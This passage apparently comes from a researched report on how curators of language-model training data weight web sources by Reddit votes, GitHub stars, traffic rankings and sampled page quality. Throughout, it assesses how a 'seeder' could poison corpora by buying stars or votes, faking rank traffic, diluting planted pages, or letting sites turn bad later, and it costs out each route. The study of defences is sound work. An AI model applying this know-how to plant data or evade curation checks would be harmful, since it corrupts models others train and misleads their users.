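Reddit counts the author's own upvote, so a post starts with a score of 1 and reaches 3 with two upvotes from other people, if nobody downvotes it. A seeder with two friends could manage that without buying votes. OpenWebText2's rule may be even weaker. If it simply added up the scores, three posts of the same link would reach 3 with only their authors' votes.

The cutoff excludes little besides links that nobody noticed. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) reports a median score of 5 for Reddit posts with political memes and 4 for those with non-political memes. Posts with racist memes had a median of 3, so at least half of them scored high enough for WebText's rule. Links to articles may score differently from memes, but these figures suggest that a score of 3 is quite ordinary.

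A higher cutoff would quickly reduce coverage. A cutoff of 6 would exclude at least half of the meme posts, including the political ones. The mean scores were 225 for political memes and 125 for the others, far above the medians, so a small number of posts received most of the votes. Keeping only those posts would leave much less text, probably with a larger share about politics.

Even a very high score doesn't show that the linked page is accurate. Voters can judge a headline without opening the link, and most readers can't check a claim about an unfamiliar subject. A page claiming that full moons cause earthquakes could easily get more votes than a careful explanation of the tides.

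The text in the corpus may differ from the text people voted on, because Reddit users vote on a page as it is when someone posts it, whereas WebText and OpenWebText2 contain many pages downloaded later. As with Wikipedia references, anyone who bought Anna's lapsed domain between the vote and the download would have benefited from the votes for her article.

### How early votes attract more

A seeder can get a high score without supplying all the votes. In an experiment reported in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave randomly chosen Reddit posts an upvote or a downvote. Compared with posts left alone, the upvoted posts were 7.9% more likely to reach a score of at least 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Downvoted posts generally did worse, but the downvotes didn't affect their chance of reaching these high scores.

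These are relative increases in a small chance. If 10 in every 1,000 untreated posts reached 2,000, the upvote would raise that to between 12 and 13. One early vote is therefore unlikely to get a particular page to the top, though it could help someone who posts thousands of pages.

The probable cause is Reddit's default ranking, which favors posts that get votes soon after they appear, so more people see them and can vote for them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) also cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of a site's users only read, 9% vote or edit, and 1% contribute new material. If that is roughly right, a few coordinated accounts can outvote a much larger audience. They can also downvote competing posts to make their own more visible. On Digg, an older link-sharing site, users had little chance of reaching the front page unless they had many friends to cast the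 first votes.

This snowball effect barely matters at WebText's cutoff, because two votes are enough even if no one else upvotes the link. It matters more at a higher cutoff, since genuine users may then supply some of the extra votes a seeder needs.

### GitHub stars and the quality of code

GitHub, where programmers publish code, has a similar signal. Users can star a repository, a project's collection of files. Several developers had used stars to choose training data before Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested whether this helps. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Java, JavaScript and Python files, adding a different filter each time. One filter kept only files from repositories with at least 5 stars.

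The table shows how often each model could exactly reproduce a line that the researchers had removed from a working program.

| Added filter | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| At least 5 stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |
| Reasonable share of comments | 62% | 59% | 44% |
| Stricter removal of near-copies | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| No files that split into unusually many tokens | 67% | 65% | 45% |

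The star filter did worst, though it tied for last in JavaScript. It also lowered scores on writing whole functions by 3 to 6 points in every language, where the score is the share of problems a model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

Part of the loss could have come from the smaller dataset, since the filter cut the text by 69%, from 268 gigabytes to 83. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the one restricted to starred repositories must have repeated its files more often. But it fell behind early in training, when repetition should have mattered little, and Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that the selected files were also worse. The tests may explain some of this, because they require short, self-contained functions, which may be less common in popular repositories than in student exercises and small personal projects.

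### The market for fake stars

Stars are also for sale. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He et al., 2024) found prices from $0.10 to $2.00 per star. The smallest orders from the sellers it lists would have cost between $2.40 and $81, for at least 20 stars each. One such order would get every file in a repository past a 5-star filter, so a seeder wouldn't have to pay again for each planted document.

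He and colleagues searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same repositories within short periods, as they might if a seller controlled them. The search flagged 6.0 million of 326 million stars. To avoid accusing projects that had received a few fake stars by accident, the researchers then looked for repositories with a sudden burst of flagged stars, and found 18,617.

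Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated among the projects a curator would consider popular. In July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had been part of a suspected fake-star campaign. The detection method can misjudge individual cases, but it found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed.

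GitHub's rules forbid stars that users buy, exchange or give in return for a reward. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns and 57% of the participating accounts had disappeared, compared with 5% and 4% in random samples. However, most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think these were probably malware. GitHub may therefore have removed them for their content rather than for how they got their stars. A repository full of misleading but harmless-looking text might stay up much longer.

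In one case, a repository posing as a machine-learning project collected 197 suspected fake stars, and its owner added a link to malware six months after creating the repository. About a year later, 175 of the stars were still there.

Fake stars did little to attract real ones. In the study's statistical model, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a slight decrease. The effect of real stars was about five times as large. Fake stars are therefore a poor way for a company to build a following, but they can still help a seeder, who only needs the count to be above the cutoff on the day a curator copies it.

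If Reddit votes cost the same as GitHub stars, which is only a guess, the two extra votes that WebText required would cost $0.20 to $4 per page, or $50 to $1,000 for 250 pages. A cutoff of 100 would raise the total to between $2,500 and $50,000. Each page would need its own votes, whereas a repository's stars cover all the files in it.

### Making votes harder to fake

Curators could give more weight to votes from accounts with a convincing history. He et al. suggest that GitHub do this with stars. About 78% of the accounts in the suspected campaigns did almost nothing except star repositories, and another 7% mostly starred and copied them. The remaining 15% also wrote code and created projects. If only stars from that last group counted, a seeder would need to buy about 34 stars to get 5 that counted, which would cost between $3.40 and $68 at the same prices. Sellers would probably adapt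 by making more accounts look active and charging more for them.

Account age would be less useful, because the accounts that starred repositories in groups had been active for about as long as ordinary ones. Weighting by activity also reduces the influence of honest people who read a lot but rarely post.

A curator could also count a link only if it scored at least 3 in each of three subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities. A link would then need six votes instead of two, but the same two accounts could cast all six. To prevent that, the curator would need to know who voted, and Reddit doesn't publish this, although GitHub shows who starred a repository. The rule would also exclude Anna's article if only sailors on one forum found it useful.

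Real use is harder to fake than approval. Of 738 software packages linked to repositories with suspected campaigns, 70% had no dependent packages. A curator of code could therefore count dependent projects instead of stars, and a seeder would then have to create projects that appeared to use the planted one. The nearest equivalent for a web page is a link from another site, but link farms can fake those.

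Finally, a curator could discard suspicious stars using a detector like the one He and colleagues built. This would help little at a cutoff of 5, because the detector looks for campaigns of at least 50 fake stars and would miss anyone who bought 20. With a cutoff well above 50, a seeder would have to buy enough stars to risk detection. But *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) found that fewer than 5% of Java repositories had even 10 stars, so a cutoff that high would also exclude nearly all honest projects.

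## Web popularity rankings

Popularity rankings try to measure a website's audience, including the majority of readers who never vote on its pages or link to them, by counting visits or a proxy for visits. Many are free to download, so a curator could easily turn them into source weights. However, no major open corpus appears to use Tranco or Google's Chrome list, the two rankings researchers now favour. Ostendorff surveyed the filters behind large corpora and found no popularity rankings among them.

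Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether popular pages train better models than unpopular ones. ClueWeb22, a research collection of web pages from 2022, sorts pages into tiers using a commercial search engine's estimates of their popularity. Yu and colleagues' crawling experiment used 900 million pages from one of these tiers, but all their simulated crawlers chose from that same tier, so the results don't show how popularity affects training.

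### What each ranking counts

Nobody can see all the traffic on the web, so each publisher counts whatever it can observe.

Alexa, which belonged to Amazon, counted page visits by people who had installed its browser extension. It claimed a panel of millions, but Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Tranco* that the extensions they could find had at most a million users. Amazon closed the service in May 2022, but the list remained available into 2023.

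Cisco Umbrella ranks domain names by the number of different internet addresses that send lookups for them to Cisco's domain name system (DNS) service. A device uses DNS to find a website's numeric address before opening the site. Many of the lookups come from software rather than readers, and some are for misspelled names. When Le Pochat and colleagues visited the names on the list in May 2018, only 49% returned a working page.

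Majestic also uses links, but more simply than the centrality scores do. It divides internet addresses into blocks of 256 and ranks a site by how many blocks contain at least one site that links to it. A thousand link-farm sites on one server would therefore count only once.

The Chrome User Experience Report, or CrUX, counts pages that finish loading for Chrome users who sync their browsing history and share usage statistics with Google. Google has published the CrUX rankings monthly since March 2021, in bands such as the top 1,000 or the top 5,000 rather than as exact ranks.

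### How Tranco combines the lists

Le Pochat and colleagues created Tranco because the existing lists disagreed and changed quickly. The four lists they studied contained about 2.82 million sites between them but had only about 70,000 in common. After Alexa changed its method in January 2018, about half of its list changed every day.

According to Tranco's *Methodology*, the ranking now combines Umbrella, Majestic, CrUX and two more lists based on lookups, Cloudflare Radar and Farsight. It averages them over 30 days using the Dowdall rule, which gives the top site on a list one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. A site's score is

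S(x) = (1/150) × Σ 1/r(x)

where r(x) is the site's rank on one list on one day, and the sum covers all 150 combinations of five lists and 30 days. As Tranco (2025) specifies, a site gets no points from a list that doesn't rank it.

If a seeder's site reaches 10,000th place on Umbrella for one day and appears nowhere else, it gets 1/10,000 of a point for that day and nothing for the other 149 entries, so its score is 0.0001/150, or about 0.00000067. An honest site that is 600,000th on all five lists every day scores 1/600,000, or about 0.0000017, 2.5 times as much. The seeder could also score 0.00000067 by holding 300,000th place on Umbrella for all 30 days.

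Because CrUX reports only rank bands, Tranco assigns every site in a band the geometric mean of the band's limits. For example, Tranco treats a site between 10,000th and 50,000th place as ranked √(10,000 × 50,000), or about 22,361st.

### Which rankings match real traffic

In *Toppling Top Lists*, Ruth, Kumar and colleagues (2022) checked the rankings against records from Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for about a quarter of the top sites. They ranked Cloudflare's customers by seven measures of traffic, including page requests and the number of different visitors. They compared the Cloudflare customers on each published list with an equal number of the busiest sites in Cloudflare's records.

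They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index can look low even when two lists agree well. For example, two lists of 100 sites that share 90 have an index of 90/110, or 0.82. The last column of the table converts the index into the share of sites the two lists have in common.

| Ranking | Jaccard index | Sites in common |
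|---|---|---|
| CrUX | 0.23 to 0.43 | 37% to 60% |
| Umbrella | 0.17 to 0.29 | 29% to 45% |
| Alexa | 0.13 to 0.19 | 23% to 32% |
| Majestic | 0.13 to 0.15 | 23% to 26% |

CrUX matched Cloudflare best on all seven measures. Its 37% to 60% overlap is better than it looks, because some of Cloudflare's own measures shared only 44% of their sites. CrUX also made fewer large errors. Of the Cloudflare sites in Alexa's top 10,000, 27% belonged outside the top 100,000, compared with 1% for CrUX.

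Tranco ranked in the middle, but at the time it combined Alexa, Umbrella and Majestic. It has since replaced Alexa and added CrUX, so it may now match traffic better. The comparison also leaves out many of the largest sites, because none of the top ten used Cloudflare.

Majestic's poor match suggests that links are a weak guide to visits. It may still suit a curator who cares more about which sites other publishers cite than about which ones people open.

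### What it costs to get onto a list

Le Pochat and colleagues also tested how much fake activity would put their own domains on each list.

| Ranking | Fake activity | Rank reached |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, through the extension | 1 page visit | in the top million |
| Alexa, through the extension | 12 page visits | 370,461 |
| Alexa, through a paid tracking service | up to 16,000 requests a day | 28,798 |
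| Umbrella | lookups from about 1,000 addresses | about 200,000 |
| Majestic | $500 worth of links | in the top million |

Only about 20% of the attempts through Alexa's extension worked, but each cost almost nothing. The paid tracking service started at $19.99 a month. Majestic was the most expensive and slowest to manipulate, and the team spent two and a half months buying links. The rank lasted more than two months after the purchases stopped, because Majestic counts a link for up to 120 days. Alexa and Majestic also accepted data about domains that didn't exist. The team reported all this to the companies, but none of them removed the test domains.

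*Getting Under Alexa's Umbrella* (Rweyemamu, Lauinger and colleagues, 2019) found that a domain with no real visitors could stay in Alexa's top 100,000 with 217 fake visits a day from seven fake users. A place in Umbrella's top 100,000 took about 24,000 requests a day. Ranks also improved at weekends without extra fake traffic, in one case from 448,000th to 299,000th on Alexa, presumably because similarly ranked sites had fewer visitors then.

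A seeder may be able to get a high ranking without faking traffic, by registering an expired domain that many devices still contact. One of the expired domains that So and colleagues registered, a former file-sharing service, still received traffic from 2.5 million IP addresses. If enough of the devices at those addresses used Cisco's DNS service, the domain could rank well on Umbrella regardless of what its new owner published there.

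#### How much averaging helps

Tranco is harder to manipulate because a site's rank on one list for one day has little effect on its Tranco rank. For the list of 31 October 2018, Le Pochat and colleagues calculated that a site on only one of the four source lists would have had to rank 11,091st for one day, or 332,778th for 30 days, to enter Tranco's top million. To enter the top 100,000, it would have had to rank 982nd for one day or 29,479th for 30 days. They conclude that manipulating Tranco takes at least four times as much effort as reaching the same rank on a single list.

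An estimated 1,000 page views were enough for 10,000th place on Alexa, and a single day at that rank would have put a site in Tranco's top million. Averaging therefore raised the number of fake visits needed for entry from one to roughly a thousand, which is still trivial. Alexa is gone, but Tranco still uses Umbrella. A month in Umbrella's top 100,000 would have earned at least 3.3 times the score required for Tranco's top million in 2018, though that threshold has probably changed since then and Cisco may have improved Umbrella's defences.

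More recent work still treats manipulation as a problem. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a detector for malicious domains, leaves popularity rankings out of its inputs because earlier attacks on detectors that used them had been effective. In *Evaluating design decisions and bias resistance for passive DNS-based domain rankings* (2026), Le Pochat, Fernandez and colleagues built a ranking from raw lookup data to see which design choices matter. One choice, weighting lookups by how long a device or network may store the answer before asking again, severely affected the ranking's resistance to manipulation. The weighting is meant to make up for lookups that stored answers prevent, but it is probably easy to exploit because a domain's owner chooses the storage time.

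None of these experiments manipulated CrUX's ranks, which Google began publishing after the 2018 and 2019 studies. A seeder would presumably have to imitate many Chrome users who had agreed to share their data. It is unclear how hard that is or how well Google detects it.

### Sites without a rank

Tranco's standard list has one million domains, while Common Crawl's summer 2026 graph has 119.7 million, so at least 99% of the domains in the graph have no Tranco rank. Some ranked domains are also of no use to a curator. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) looked up every domain on the list of 25 February 2026 and got no address for 106,589 of them.

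CrUX is much larger, with about 18 million entries in June 2023. That equals 8% of the 235.0 million hosts in Common Crawl's graph, or 40% of the 45.5 million hosts that the crawler visited in February 2026. The second comparison is more useful because most hosts in the graph have no crawled pages. Both percentages are upper limits, since some CrUX sites may not be in the crawl. Tranco lacks this wider coverage because it uses only the first million entries from each source.

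Popularity rankings often omit even sites important enough to have had their credibility assessed. Of the 2,672 domains in *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset for warning readers about misinformation, only 704 (26%) were on Tranco's list, and 56 were in its top 10,000.

Global rankings also underrate sites that are popular in one country. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) checked Tranco for the 50 most visited sites in each of 20 EU countries, as ranked by the analytics company SimilarWeb. On average, only 45% of a country's 50 sites were in Tranco's top 1,000. Weighting sites by global rank would give a leading Latvian newspaper less weight than a moderately successful American one.

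The curator also has to decide what to do with unranked sites. Excluding them would turn the ranking into an allowlist and remove Anna's tide articles along with most of the web. Downweighting them would keep some of her pages but reduce legitimate and planted pages equally. The curator could instead leave unranked sites at normal weight and raise only the popular ones, but a new site full of planted text would then lose little of its share of the corpus.

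Giving popular sites extra weight may also add less text than expected. YouTube is one of the most visited sites, but Common Crawl reports that it supplied only 0.013% of the pages in its December 2025 crawl. Blogspot, a free blogging platform, supplied 0.89%, about 70 times as many.

### Attention and reliability

A visit doesn't show that a page was accurate or that the visitor believed it. People visit sites to check their email, watch films, gamble and read gossip, and a false story can attract more readers than its correction. A specialist's site may have a few dozen readers a month because few people need it. *DomainHarvester* (2024) is an attempt to find such trustworthy but rarely visited domains, which popularity lists miss.

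Popular sites aren't always safe. On 31 May 2018, Google's list of dangerous sites included 2,162 of the domains on Majestic's list, 1,011 on Umbrella's and 547 on Alexa's. Quad9, a DNS service that blocks harmful domains, was nevertheless using Majestic's list as an allowlist.

Some researchers have tried to solve this by trusting only domains that stay on a list for a year. Rweyemamu and colleagues found that this removed most, but not all, of the malicious domains. Google had flagged 27 of the nearly 93,000 domains that Alexa ranked every day for a year, and 292 of the about 304,000 on Umbrella. These shares are small, but Google's warnings cover malware, phishing and unwanted software, so a site that only spread false stories wouldn't appear in either count.

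A seeder who writes for crawlers doesn't need human readers, because Common Crawl finds pages through links and sitemaps, and the text filters don't measure how many people have opened a page.

If curators began to reward popularity, seeders would have to attract visitors or fake them, an expense they don't face now. But a rank applies to the whole domain, so the fake traffic needed to maintain it would cost the same whether the site held one planted page or 20,000. Anna would have to find real readers for a subject that interests few people, or accept a lower weight than a seeder who had bought an audience.

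## Judging a site from a sample of its pages

Links, citations, votes and visits all depend on other people noticing a site. A curator can instead read some of a site's pages and assume that the rest are similar. This works even for a site that nobody links to, so both Anna and a seeder could get a good score without an audience or a newspaper's approval.

### From page scores to a site score

Suppose a quality classifier scores every page from 0 to 1, and two sites have five pages each.

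| Site | Page scores | Mean | Median | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's site | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Gardening club | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 60% |

The two sites have the same mean score. The club's site has a higher median and a larger share of pages above 0.5, although Anna wrote the two best pages. If the curator raised the threshold to 0.8, the share of pages above it would be 40% for Anna's site and zero for the club's.

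The mean uses every page's score, but a few very high scores can dominate it. The median resists extreme scores, but a site's owner can exploit this. If 60% of the pages score well, the median stays high whatever the owner puts on the other 40%. The share of pages above a threshold counts every bad page, but with a threshold of 0.5 it treats a score of 0.51 like 0.99. Ostendorff used the median to compare hosts' quality with their centrality, and the share above 0.5 to decide how deeply to crawl them.

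A curator who already has all the pages and a classifier that takes little compute could score each page separately. A site score is more useful when the crawler hasn't fetched most of the pages yet, or when judging a page takes a lot of labor or compute because a person or a large model has to check its facts.

### How much pages on one site have in common

A sample can only represent a site if its pages resemble each other. The between-host share measures this. It is the fraction of the variation in page scores that lies between hosts rather than within them:

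s = b / (b + w)

Here b is the variance of the hosts' true average scores, and w is the variance of pages around their own host's average. If all the pages on each host had the same score but hosts differed, s would be 1. If every host had the same average, s would be 0, and the curator could learn nothing about a page's score from its host.

Ostendorff measured how much of the variation in page scores was between hosts for ten classifiers, using the 3.0 million pages from his centrality test. The share ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, or about half. Individual pages can still differ a lot from their site's average. In a smaller sample of 27,950 hosts, page scores on Li and colleagues' classifier were typically about 0.21 above or below their host's average.

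Some of the similarity comes from language rather than from how well a site is run. About half the hosts in the smaller sample are in English, and Li and colleagues' classifier gives them an average score of 0.04 and the others 0.37. That gap alone could account for about 45% of the variation between hosts. Without it, the classifier's between-host share would fall from 0.56 to about 0.42. But language can't explain the result for the educational-value classifier, which scores the two groups almost equally and still has a between-host share of 0.55.

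### Sampling first, then crawling deeper

Ostendorff proposes a method called sample-then-deepen, in which a crawler fetches three pages from each host, scores them, and then fully crawls the hosts with the best samples. The share of good pages among the three had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share among the host's remaining pages. The correlation was 0.57 with five pages and rose little beyond 15 to 20 pages.

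He simulated this crawler on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and compared it with one that crawled every host to the same shallow depth. When the crawlers could fetch only a small share of the pages, the one that sampled first collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as the shallow one. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the crawlers were allowed to fetch more, because choosing pages well matters less when a crawler can fetch nearly all of them. Crawling the most central hosts deeply did hardly better than treating all hosts equally.

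Sampling three pages from each of the 45.5 million hosts that Common Crawl visited in February 2026 would be practical, since it would involve at most 137 million pages, or 6.5% of the pages it collected that month.

Nobody has trained a model on pages chosen this way. The simulation used the same classifier to choose hosts and to count good pages, so the figure of 7.8 shows that the crawler finds pages the classifier scores highly, which may not be the pages that improve a model. The simulation also left out hosts with few pages, and Ostendorff warns that three pages may not be enough to judge hosts in general. A real crawler also can't draw a random sample from pages it hasn't discovered. Its first three pages would probably be ones linked from the front page, which the site's owner chooses.

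### Correcting for a small sample

A sample of three good pages doesn't show that the whole site is good. A mediocre site can yield such a sample by luck, and among millions of sites many will. The usual correction moves a site's estimated quality towards the average for all sites, and moves it further when the sample is smaller.

The averages of *k* random pages differ from site to site for two reasons. The sites really differ, which contributes a variance of b, and the samples differ by luck, which contributes w/*k*. The sample's reliability is the fraction of this variance that comes from real differences:

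R = b / (b + w/k) = ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

R is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of a site's true average from its sample average. The corrected estimate is therefore

estimate = R × sample average + (1 − R) × prior

where the prior is the average for all sites.

With a between-host share of 0.5, a sample of three pages has a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75. Suppose a good page scores 1, a bad page scores 0, and 20% of pages across all sites are good. A site with three good pages out of three then gets an estimate of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Adding one imaginary page with a score of 0.2 to the sample gives the same answer more easily, since (3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.8.

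| Pages sampled | Reliability | Estimate if all are good | Estimate if all are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

These estimates are probably too confident for pages that a curator has sorted into good and bad. If three pages had a reliability of 0.75, their correlation with the rest of the site should be about 0.8 or higher, but Ostendorff found 0.53. This may be partly because he measured the between-host share on exact scores, and turning scores into a yes or no discards information. Working backwards from 0.53 gives a between-host share of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, the curator would add four imaginary pages instead of one, and the site with three good pages would get only (3 + 0.8)/7 = 0.54.

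The correction reduces the gain from spreading planted text over many tiny sites. A site whose only page is rated good would score 1.0 without the correction, 0.6 with a between-host share of 0.5, and 0.36 with a share of 0.2. But even 0.36 is well above the prior, so a seeder would still gain from each such site.

### Two thresholds in use

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used site scores to find mathematical text that their classifier had missed. They trained the classifier on 500,000 mathematical pages and 500,000 ordinary ones, applied it to 40 billion pages from Common Crawl, and kept the highest-scoring pages. Then they grouped the crawl by domain and treated a domain as mathematical if they had kept more than 10% of its pages.

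For DeepSeekMath, people looked through a domain's addresses and marked the parts that contained mathematics, such as mathoverflow.net/questions, rather than admitting the whole domain. The team used the pages there that the classifier had missed as new examples of good text and trained the classifier again. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, and they stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98% of them.

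A small model trained on this corpus did better on mathematical tests than models trained on three earlier collections. The comparison doesn't show how much the domain rule contributed, since the corpus was also larger and covered more languages. As published, the rule has no correction for a site's size, so a two-page site with one mathematical page would pass at 50%. The human check makes such mistakes less serious, though it would be hard to repeat for subjects that take up more of the web than mathematics.

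China uses a site's share of bad pages to exclude it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, which can be a domain, a company must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check each source again after collecting the data. An earlier document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), set the same limit, but its rule on sources didn't specify random sampling. (TC260 is China's standards committee for cybersecurity.)

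Sample size makes a big difference to a rule like this. Suppose 10% of a site's pages are unlawful, twice the limit. If the company checks 20 pages, there is a 39% chance that it finds no more than one and accepts the site. If it checks 100, the chance of finding five or fewer is about 6%.

A site can also be within the limit and still contain a lot of bad text. On a site with 5,000 pages, 5% is 250 pages, as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger. The standard therefore also requires companies to filter all training data for unlawful content. It is unclear how strictly the authorities enforce the standard. According to a note with the English translation, its more stringent measures may not be enforceable, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

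### Choosing domains by how well models predict them

A curator can also score a site without deciding in advance what a good page looks like. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) describes a method that compares existing models' loss on a domain's pages, which measures how badly they predict the text, with their scores on a benchmark. If models with lower loss tend to score higher, the method treats the domain as useful training data for that benchmark.

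For example, suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 on a science test. If their losses on Anna's pages are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, her site looks useful, because the better models also predict its pages better. If their losses on a shopping site are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, that site doesn't look useful, even though the weakest model predicts its pages better than Anna's.

The researchers measured the losses of 90 public models on 9,841 domains. They then trained a classifier to tell pages on the selected domains from pages on the others, and used it to filter individual pages. Their main tests trained new models with 160 million parameters. Most of the follow-up experiments, which used models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, suggested larger gains. The method takes little compute because it needs no new language models to choose the data.

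With so many domains and only 90 models, however, some domains will look useful by chance. If the models were independent and no domain had any real connection with the benchmark, about 580 of the 9,841 would still have a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative. Public models often share training data and designs, so the number could be higher. The classifier should reduce this problem because it learns what the selected domains have in common.

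Because of that final step, a seeder also doesn't need to own a selected domain. A new site can score well by resembling the selected ones, as with the classifier trained on Wikipedia's references. The method also has the same blind spot as other quality filters, because the first tests it targeted covered predicting missing words, everyday physics and school science.

### Predicting credibility

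An alternative is to predict a site's credibility. The best model that Kondrup and colleagues trained on links and text had an average error of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it rates a site 0.6, the correct rating could easily be 0.5 or 0.7, so the ratings suit modest changes in weight better than decisions about which sites to exclude.

When asked to rate sites from their names alone, the language model GPT-5-mini had an average error of 0.162, hardly better than the 0.167 from guessing the same score for every site. Letting it search the web reduced the error only to 0.158. Without search, it gave no rating for between 20% and 40% of the sites, almost always because it lacked enough information about them. Rating sites by name is also a poor defence in principle, because the rating depends on what the model learned about the site in training, so a seeder who had influenced an earlier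 model could benefit from that model's ratings.

In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) judged sites by their articles. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, 100 each of low, medium and high credibility. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to check each article's facts against Google results and look for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. They did not tell the model which site had published the article. A simple decision tree then turned the results for all of a site's articles into a rating.

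Newer articles counted for more. An article's weight was

1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

so an article from the newest year got a weight of 1, one from the year before got 1/2, and one from two years before got 1/3. With these weights, 88.4% of the ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check. Without them, 83.4% did. GPT-5.5, which read up to five articles from each site, matched 58.9%.

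The article method was 92% accurate on 60 sites whose articles had all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. Half of these sites didn't exist when the model came out. This is encouraging for judging new sites, which have few links to go by. The method's decision tree gave no importance to page design and hardly any to popularity, measured by a site's rank by incoming links.

Small samples need correcting because a single article can decide a site's rating. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Fox News a low rating, but the dataset had only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so the method rated the site highly credible. Another site had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The newest article had 71% of the weight, and when the model misjudged it, the site's rating rose from medium to high. Eldifrawi and colleagues examined 11 errors from one round of testing, and none involved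 a site with eight or more articles. They recommend using more than eight recent articles per site.

Checking the whole web this way would be expensive. Eight articles from each of the 119.7 million domains in Common Crawl's summer 2026 graph would total nearly a billion, and each article would need a web search and several judgements by a large model. A curator could more realistically check only the sites that would get the most extra weight.

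### Sites where only some pages are planted

Suppose a seeder runs a site with 5,000 pages, of which 500 are planted and the rest are harmless articles about cooking. A random sample of three pages has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of including no planted ones. If the site then gets a good score that applies to every page, the 500 planted pages get it too.

| Planted share | Planted pages | Chance that three pages miss them | Pages needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
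|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 250 | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 50 | 97% | 290 |

A site can also keep a high score after one planted page is found. If one of the three pages is bad, the corrected estimate with a between-host share of 0.5 is (2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55, still far above the average of 0.2. Averaging pages counts planted text the same as any other weak page, but a curator might want a single clear case to trigger a closer look at the whole site.

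A seeder can easily dilute planted text if a program can write the harmless pages. Keeping 500 planted pages within a 5% limit would take 9,500 other pages, compared with 4,500 for a 10% limit. Halving the limit therefore roughly doubles the number of harmless pages needed, but the seeder may only have to generate more of them, such as recipes, with the same program.

A curator worried about a particular subject can do better by sampling only the pages on that subject. Suppose the 500 planted pages are about kettles, and the site also has 500 honest pages about kettles. Three random pages from those 1,000 would miss all the planted ones 12.5% of the time, compared with 73% for three from the whole site. The curator could also score each section of a site separately, much as Shao and colleagues marked the mathematical parts of a domain. A seeder can get around section scores by mixing planted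 pages with harmless ones, but hiding from a search by subject is harder because planted text has to mention its subject to be useful.

Platforms with many authors also have a mix of good and bad pages, but for a different reason. The people who write the good pages often have no connection to the seeder.

### Sites that turn later

A seeder can also publish only good pages until the site has a high score. Some customers of private blog networks served malicious content only months after gaining their links, and a seeder could wait much longer.

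Suppose a site publishes 1,000 pages a year, all of them accurate for four years and all of them planted in the fifth. By the end of the fifth year, 20% of its pages are planted. With the weights that Eldifrawi and colleagues used, the planted pages account for 44% of the total weight, so the site's score falls much faster than it would if every page counted equally. But the accurate pages still outweigh the planted ones, and the site could pass a test that required only that most of its text be reliable.

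The same weights let a bad site recover quickly. If a site published 40 false articles in 2024 and none in 2025, 14 accurate articles in 2026 would be enough to outweigh them. This is reasonable for a reader deciding whether to trust the site today, but the 40 false articles may still be in the corpus.

A curator of training data can avoid both problems by scoring each year separately and applying the score only to pages from that year. In the example, the fifth year would get a bad score without affecting the first four. The curator would need to sample pages from every year, and shouldn't use the site's earlier record as the prior for a new year, because that would raise the score of the planted pages. Planting spread evenly over the years would still be hard to catch, because a site where 10% of the pages were planted every year would have the same score throughout.

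### Well-written false text

The chances of missing a planted page are correct only if any planted page in the sample will be recognized. A quality classifier usually can't recognize one, because it doesn't check whether a page is true. If all 500 planted pages are well written, even sampling every page wouldn't lower the site's score, and the planted pages might raise it if the cooking articles were worse.

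It is unclear how often this would happen, because nobody seems to have tested these classifiers on pairs of true and false pages written equally well. Researchers could easily do so by taking a few thousand accurate articles, changing the central claim in each without changing the style, and comparing the scores. Gururangan and colleagues' results for news outlets suggest that the difference would be small.

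Checking facts against search results is more promising. It should work well for a false claim about a famous event, which many reliable pages contradict. But for a claim about an obscure brand of kettle, most of the results might be the seeder's own pages, which would make the planted article appear well supported.

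## Sites where anyone can publish

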